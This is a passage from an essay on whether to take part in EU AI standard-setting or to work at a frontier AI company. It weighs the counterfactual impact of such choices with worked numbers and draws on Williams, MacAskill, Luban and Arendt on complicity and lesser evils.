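The committee eventually lost some of its control because of delays. The Council of the EU presentation *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) gives the original deadline as April 2025 and attributes the slow progress partly to experts who were new to drafting and to the time that consensus takes. In October 2025, the technical boards that supervise the committee decided that a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). The aim was to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. If the public enquiry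 on a draft went well, the boards would skip the formal vote.

MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reports that leaders of several of the projects objected that this broke the organisations' own rules. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reports the organisations' reply that the departure was exceptional and meant to deliver the standards on time. Both sides had a point, since companies need to know how to comply with the law, but a handful of selected people could now rewrite a clause on which a volunteer had spent two years building agreement.

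The quality-management standard, EN 18286, followed a more ordinary process. Its public enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. National bodies could vote and comment, while 17 partner organisations, including ETUC, could only comment. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the approval vote closed on 11 June, and Digital Policy Alert (2026) dates the adoption to 12 July. The risk-management standard, which matters more for safety, was still a draft when Luxembourg's standards site, Portail Qualité, listed 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development.

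### What one clause is worth

Suppose an expert wants a standard to require fresh safety tests whenever a developer changes a model in a way that could give it new dangerous abilities. The clause would be worth 40 points. It has a 0.3 chance of passing if she takes part and a 0.1 chance if she doesn't. She therefore adds:

40 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 8

The clause will probably fail, and she will have spent many evenings on it without result. If it passes, there is a one in three chance that it would have passed without her, so the full 40 points would overstate her impact, though she will be tempted to claim them. The 8 points are a fair estimate of her impact before anyone knows the outcome.

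The 0.1 estimate assumes the seat would otherwise stay empty. For a role that only one person can hold, such as editor, the estimate depends on who else would take it.

| If she stays away | Chance that the clause passes | Her impact |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes her place | 0.10 | 8.0 |
| An employee of a company that opposes the clause | 0.04 | 10.4 |
| Another concerned expert with less experience | 0.25 | 2.0 |

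The company's employee can lower the chance only from 0.1 to 0.04 because it was already low, so displacing an opponent is worth just 2.4 points more than filling an empty seat. Displacing an ally wastes most of her effort, and she would do better to look for a working group with no concerned expert.

If there is a one-in-five chance that the Commission's reviewers would insist on the clause after the committee had left it out, the expert's impact falls from 8 points to 6.4.

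Blocking a bad clause works the same way, except that an objection can also delay the standard. Suppose a loophole would do 25 points of harm, and her objection lowers its chance of passing from 0.6 to 0.4. The objection prevents 5 points of expected harm. If it also creates an even chance of a year's delay, and a year without the standard does 6 points of harm, the expected harm from delay is 3 points, which leaves a net benefit of 2. Some participants suspect that large companies welcome such delays because they prefer to settle matters at the international level, so an objector may be helping the people she is arguing against.

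Before committing, the expert should ask who will finish the draft. If she would be in the small group that does, her chance of getting the clause through might be 0.5, and her impact 16 points. If she would be commenting from outside, her chance might be 0.15, and her impact only 2 points. She can't look up the group's members, because the committee's code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman closed her inquiry into the Commission's oversight of the process. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that she found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. For now, the expert's best source is probably somebody at her national standards body who will tell her how many people are actually writing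 the draft.

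## When a favourable estimate does not justify taking the job

The engineer who makes AI models more capable improves matters by 1.1 points in the more generous version of her estimate, even though she thinks her assigned work is harmful. If she takes the job for that reason, she is relying on the claim that someone worse would otherwise do it. Even if the claim is true, she may still be unsure whether it is acceptable to do work she believes is wrong.

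Some jobs are wrong to take regardless of who would otherwise do them. Cholbi, in *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*, counts a job as wrong in itself if it involves killing or severely injuring people, cheating them, violating their rights or causing them significant harm. One of his examples is research to develop deadlier microbial weapons. On that view, George, the chemist who could slow down a weapons programme by joining it, should refuse the job no matter who would replace him. It is harder to say whether training larger AI models is wrong in itself, because people disagree about whether it does significant harm.

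Cholbi also denies that anyone has a duty to take the job in which they would do the most good. He imagines Gina, a biochemist who can either do research she enjoys or lobby for a drug that would help hundreds of premature babies a year. He thinks she is free to choose the research, partly because several of her classmates could do the lobbying. That reason is weaker if the classmates wouldn't much care whether the drug was approved. But he also argues that a duty to do the most good would apply again to every later job offer, leaving her no career of her own. This argument holds however little her classmates care about the drug.

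### Williams on integrity

A strict utilitarian holds people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. Williams calls this doctrine negative responsibility and objects that it leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions. Under this doctrine, if George refuses the job and his rival speeds up the research, the extra weapons count against George as if he had worked on them himself.

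Williams connects that idea with integrity. People can give up many of their aims when the general good requires it, but they build their lives around a few, which he calls commitments. Suppose George's opposition to chemical weapons is one of these. The utilitarian treats it as one satisfaction among many and tells George to set it aside because of what another chemist plans to do, but would tell him something different if that chemist were less zealous. In *Utilitarianism For and Against*, Williams calls this demand "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity", because it separates George's actions from his convictions.

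Williams argues that a utilitarian can dismiss George's disgust as squeamishness only if George is already a utilitarian. If George thought that only consequences mattered, his disgust would be an unpleasant feeling with little weight against other people's lives. But he doesn't think that, so his disgust expresses a belief that the work is wrong, and calling him squeamish doesn't show that the belief is false.

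Williams accepted that it may sometimes be right to take part in a wrong to prevent a worse one. In his other example, a traveller called Jim comes across soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers, and the captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. Williams supposes that Jim should probably do it, though he denies that this is obvious. In George's case, however, he thinks the utilitarian answer is wrong. To explain the difference, he suggests asking how far an objection to killing people is simply an objection to their being killed, and how much it matters that the villagers are real people standing in front of Jim.

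### MacAskill's reply

MacAskill uses Jim's case to defend some harmful careers. The villager Jim shoots would have died anyway, so Jim makes nobody worse off and nineteen people better off. A surgeon who kills one patient to give her organs to five others makes that patient worse off. MacAskill thinks Sophie's job at the petrochemical company is more like Jim's choice than the surgeon's, because carbon emissions harm everyone slightly, and nobody is worse off if total emissions are no higher with her than with another engineer.

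An AI catastrophe would also threaten almost everyone, so an engineer who reduced the total risk would reduce it for nearly everyone. But Jim can see the soldiers, whereas the engineer can't be sure anyone would replace her. A 20% chance that the company would hire nobody turned her gain of 1.1 points into a loss of 0.52, and in that case she makes everyone slightly worse off.

A worker who takes the job may change who suffers the lesser harms of an AI product, such as fraud or cyberattacks. MacAskill accepts that many careers redistribute harm in this way. If she does less harm in total than her replacement would and doesn't intend any of it, he compares her to someone who diverts a runaway trolley towards fewer people. If she does as much harm or more, he thinks the good she achieves must be much greater than the harm.

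On integrity, MacAskill accepts Williams's verdict about George but argues that it doesn't apply to many other people. Some, especially students who are still working out what they believe, have no deep commitment against the job. Others have a commitment that rests on a mistake. A climate campaigner may hate the idea of working for an oil company because such work usually harms the climate. But if her deeper aim is to protect the climate, and she could do that better from inside the company, MacAskill thinks integrity requires her to revise her attitude. He cites Friedrich Engels, who worked for a capitalist firm he hated in order to support Karl Marx's research. MacAskill thinks Engels showed more integrity by doing this than he would have by refusing.

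This reply could prove too much, because somebody could equally tell George to take the post on the grounds that his deeper aim is a world with fewer chemical weapons. Williams's question about Jim helps to determine whether MacAskill's argument applies to George. It does if he objects to making weapons only because he wants fewer of them to exist, but not if he also objects to making them himself. The same is true of the campaigner.

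A candidate for an AI job can ask herself whether she would still object to doing the work if she knew for certain that refusing would leave the world slightly worse. If she would, her objection is to her own part in the work, and a better estimate of the replacement won't remove it.

### Does Schindler's case carry over?

Oskar Schindler ran factories that made mess kits and later ammunition for the German army. He used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews, and he deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. MacAskill points out that almost everyone admires Schindler's decision. He adds that we would think Schindler right to stay even if he could have escaped and saved a much smaller number.

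Schindler's case shows that working for an immoral organisation can be justified, but it gives the engineer much less support. He knew that the regime was murdering Jews and could name the people he was protecting. Even if he had overestimated his results tenfold, he would still have saved 120 people. The engineer's advantage disappears if her self-directed work is worth 9 points a unit instead of 20, and she may never find out which figure was right. We also remember Schindler because he succeeded, while other factory owners may have justified their work in a similar way and saved nobody.

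MacAskill later helped write a more cautious article, 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* (2017). It treats Schindler's case as an exception for emergencies and advises against careers that directly cause significant harm, even when the benefits seem greater. Some of its reasons concern rights. Others are practical, since such a job can damage a person's reputation and that of her allies, weaken her character, or make it more acceptable for others to take similar jobs without trying to do any good.

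The article also reports an impression that many moral philosophers would permit a serious harm if the benefits were roughly 100 times larger, while some would accept 10 times and others would demand more than 1,000. If the harm is only a side effect, benefits two to five times larger may be enough.

With discretion over 10% of the job, the engineer adds 0.9 points of harm by being better at the assigned work than her replacement, and 2 points of good through her own choices. The ratio of about 2.2 to 1 barely reaches the lowest threshold. To reach 10 to 1 she would need discretion over a third of the job, and to reach 100 to 1, about 83% of it. These thresholds assume that she knows the size of the harms and benefits, which she doesn't. Another question in the article is whether the people who bear the harm have consented to it. People outside the company have not agreed to run a greater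 risk so that she can work there.

### Working badly on purpose

Part of the good Schindler did came from running his factory badly. An employee who copies him has to deceive her employer, who pays her for honest work, and colleagues who rely on her results. Most people would excuse Schindler's deception, just as they would excuse lying to a murderer about where his victims are hiding. But an engineer who thinks her company is reckless can instead say so, refuse a task, resign or, where the law allows, go to a regulator.

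*Complicity and Lesser Evils* (Luban, 2021) includes a fable about a government lawyer serving a leader he despises. In Luban's account, if the lawyer sabotaged his agency's work, he would violate his professional duty and soon lose his job, and his colleagues would have to either support or renounce him. At an AI company, sabotage could also cause the kind of accident the saboteur fears, because a hidden flaw in a training run might make a model less safe as well as less capable. Once managers discovered the sabotage, they would have reason to distrust every employee who worries about catastrophe.

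George's case may involve a milder deception. In the earlier numbers, he advanced the weapons programme by six steps instead of ten only because he was reluctant. He deceives nobody if he does the assigned work properly and doesn't volunteer for more. But the laboratory probably wouldn't have hired him if he had said he planned to work slowly, so some of the four steps he prevents may depend on hiding his intentions.

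Open disagreement doesn't raise this problem, because the employer knows what the employee thinks and can overrule, move or dismiss her. Helmuth James von Moltke, a lawyer in German military intelligence during the Second World War, argued openly that the army should obey international law. Luban describes him speaking up alone against twenty-five others, and sometimes persuading people to oppose criminal orders. He was also secretly planning for a Germany without Hitler, but he hardly owed that regime candour. Refusing a task is equally honest if the employee doesn't pretend to be doing it.

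A candidate should therefore exclude anything she could do only in secret when she estimates her discretion. Suppose 0.06 of the engineer's discretion of 0.1 depends on quietly delaying work while claiming to do her best. Without that 0.06, her discretion is 0.04, and her impact falls from 1.1 points to −0.16.

### Officials who stayed to prevent worse

After 1945, many German officials said they had stayed in their posts to prevent something worse. Arendt (2023) summarises their argument before attacking it in *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, a 1964 essay reprinted in The Montréal Review. The officials claimed that only people inside the regime could soften its measures and help at least some of its victims, while those who withdrew were thinking only of their own souls.

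These are extreme cases, and nobody should equate an AI company with Hitler's government. Luban, who had present-day officials in mind, insists that he is comparing only the structure of the choice. He starts with the worst case because if an official could do some good by staying in that government, officials in less evil ones must be able to as well.

Bernhard Lösener's career is about as strong an example as the officials could offer. He was the Interior Ministry's legal specialist on Jewish matters and helped to draft the Nuremberg Laws of 1935, which stripped Jews of citizenship. By his own account, he fought to exempt half-Jews, which he thought protected 100,000 people. He also claimed to have persuaded Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, to spare 20,000 Jews in mixed marriages from deportation to the death camps. Some people who sought his help urged him to stay even when the work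 disgusted him.

Luban accepts that Lösener probably saved many lives, but he doubts the figures. They came from official registers, and a favourable classification did not guarantee safety. Himmler may have had other reasons for sparing the mixed marriages. Lösener also held the post for about ten years but described only his occasional battles, so his account leaves out whatever harm he did in between.

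Lösener also assumed that a Nazi Party zealot would have replaced him. Luban questions this because Lösener's superior, Wilhelm Stuckart, was to some degree on his side and might have chosen someone similar. In the formula's terms, Lösener gave his replacement a very low g₂ without checking who would do the hiring.

Even an official who is right that his replacement would be worse may have no excuse for staying. Franz Schlegelberger, who ran the German justice ministry until 1942, told the Nuernberg Military Tribunal he had feared that a worse man would take his place. The judges found much truth in this, because under his successor, Otto Thierack, the police took over the work of the courts and murdered many thousands. They still rejected the defence, because Schlegelberger had used the ministry to do the regime's dirty work, including the killing of Jews and Poles, to keep it in Hitler's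 favour. The judges suggested that these legal killings had made the later police murders easier. According to Famous Trials' *A Commentary on the Justice Trial*, they also held that a man of his stature gave the regime credibility by staying.

The simple estimate is incomplete because it treats the replacement's conduct as fixed. If the job holder makes a practice seem normal, whoever follows her may go further than they otherwise would have. For example, a respected safety researcher who approves a hasty release could make the next one easier to approve, and her estimate should include that harm.

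### An excuse for every further step

Arendt's main criticism is that "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil". Officials accepted a gradual series of measures against the Jews, each time reasoning that refusing to cooperate would make things worse, until nothing worse was possible.

A counterfactual estimate can fail in the same way. Suppose an employee does 9 points of harm in her first year, where her replacement would have done 10. Each year the company demands another 10 points from whoever holds the job.

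| Year | Her harm | Replacement's harm | Her counterfactual impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | +1 |
| 2 | 19 | 20 | +1 |
| 3 | 29 | 30 | +1 |
| 4 | 39 | 40 | +1 |

Her counterfactual impact is as favourable in the fourth year as in the first, although by then she has done 96 points of harm. If she wants to stop at some point, she needs a limit on what she will do herself, regardless of what the replacement would do.

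Arendt also rejects the excuse that an official was a mere cog whom anyone could have replaced. This may describe a bureaucracy fairly, but a court can still ask why he became a cog and remained one. She argues that adults who obey a government support it, and that it would be helpless if enough of them stopped. A company's workers are likewise replaceable only as long as other qualified people are willing to take their jobs. Luban replies that very few officials will in fact quit. That is a reasonable assumption for a candidate acting alone, but if her refusal would persuade others to refuse, she should count that as a benefit of turning the job down.

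Luban concludes that Arendt's position is too simple. As far as he can tell, neither Lösener nor Moltke lost his principles by staying. But two men, whom Luban calls unrepresentative, cannot show how often other people who stay lose theirs. He thinks staying is justified only for people who keep trying to prevent harm and have enough room to succeed, which usually requires allies or at least silent sympathisers. He suspects that regular resistance also helps people keep their judgment, because they have to rehearse their reasons and would be embarrassed to back down.

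People who stay can easily postpone that resistance. An official keeps quiet today to preserve his influence for a more important issue, then does the same when that issue arrives. Luban calls this the "effectiveness trap", a term he borrows from James Thomson, one of the first American officials to resign over the Vietnam War. The head of evaluations who saved her objections for a clear case ran the same risk.

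### Judging oneself and a stranger

Lösener's unchecked zealot suggests a more ordinary problem, which is that people tend to overrate their own motives and underrate a stranger's. A candidate knows what she intends to do in the job but usually knows only what the other finalist has done so far, so she credits herself with safety tests she hasn't run yet and judges him by the products he has shipped. He may be making the same comparison in reverse, in which case at least one of them is wrong about who would be more careful.

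80,000 Hours warns of self-delusion and overconfidence in such decisions, and notes that many of the worst people in history did harm for "the greater good". It urges particular caution when the person choosing stands to gain money, status or influence, as someone joining a frontier AI company usually does. An option that looks unusually good has also probably benefited from chance errors in the estimate, so its true value is likely to be lower.

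Modest errors can change a decision. In the base example, the candidate valued her own free work at 20 points a unit and her replacement's at 5. If the true figures are 15 and 10, her impact is 2.5 points instead of 5.35, and she could add more elsewhere (3 points). The same five-point errors would cut the engineer's impact from 1.1 points to 0.15.

The candidate can check her estimate of the replacement by asking someone who opposes her taking the job to make their own. She should give that person the advert, the history of the post and whatever she knows about the other finalists, but not her own figures. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that the replacement would be as concerned about safety as she is, and her critic thinks 80%. Her expected impact is then about 4.1 points using her figure and 2.1 using the critic's. She shouldn't just average the two figures, because the critic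 may be biased too. If her alternative is worth 3 points, the job is better only if the chance is below 58%, so the two of them can look for evidence about whether the true chance is above or below that. The critic should also estimate the chance that the company would hire nobody, which matters most when the assigned work is harmful.

Another check is to announce her intentions. MacAskill suggests that people who take high-paying jobs in order to donate should declare this publicly, so that backing out would be deeply embarrassing, or even sign a legally binding deed. Donations are easy to verify, but an engineer who promises to "push for safety" can always claim that she did. She would have to promise something more specific, such as refusing to approve a release while a required test is unfinished.

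Luban's conditions suggest some of the reasons to resign that the candidate should list before she starts, such as going a year without preventing or improving anything she can name, or losing the last colleague who would back her up. Others should be things she refuses to do, such as signing a safety report she believes is misleading. She should not waive any of them on the grounds that a worse person would replace her, since that will probably seem as true when she reaches the limit as it did when she accepted the job.
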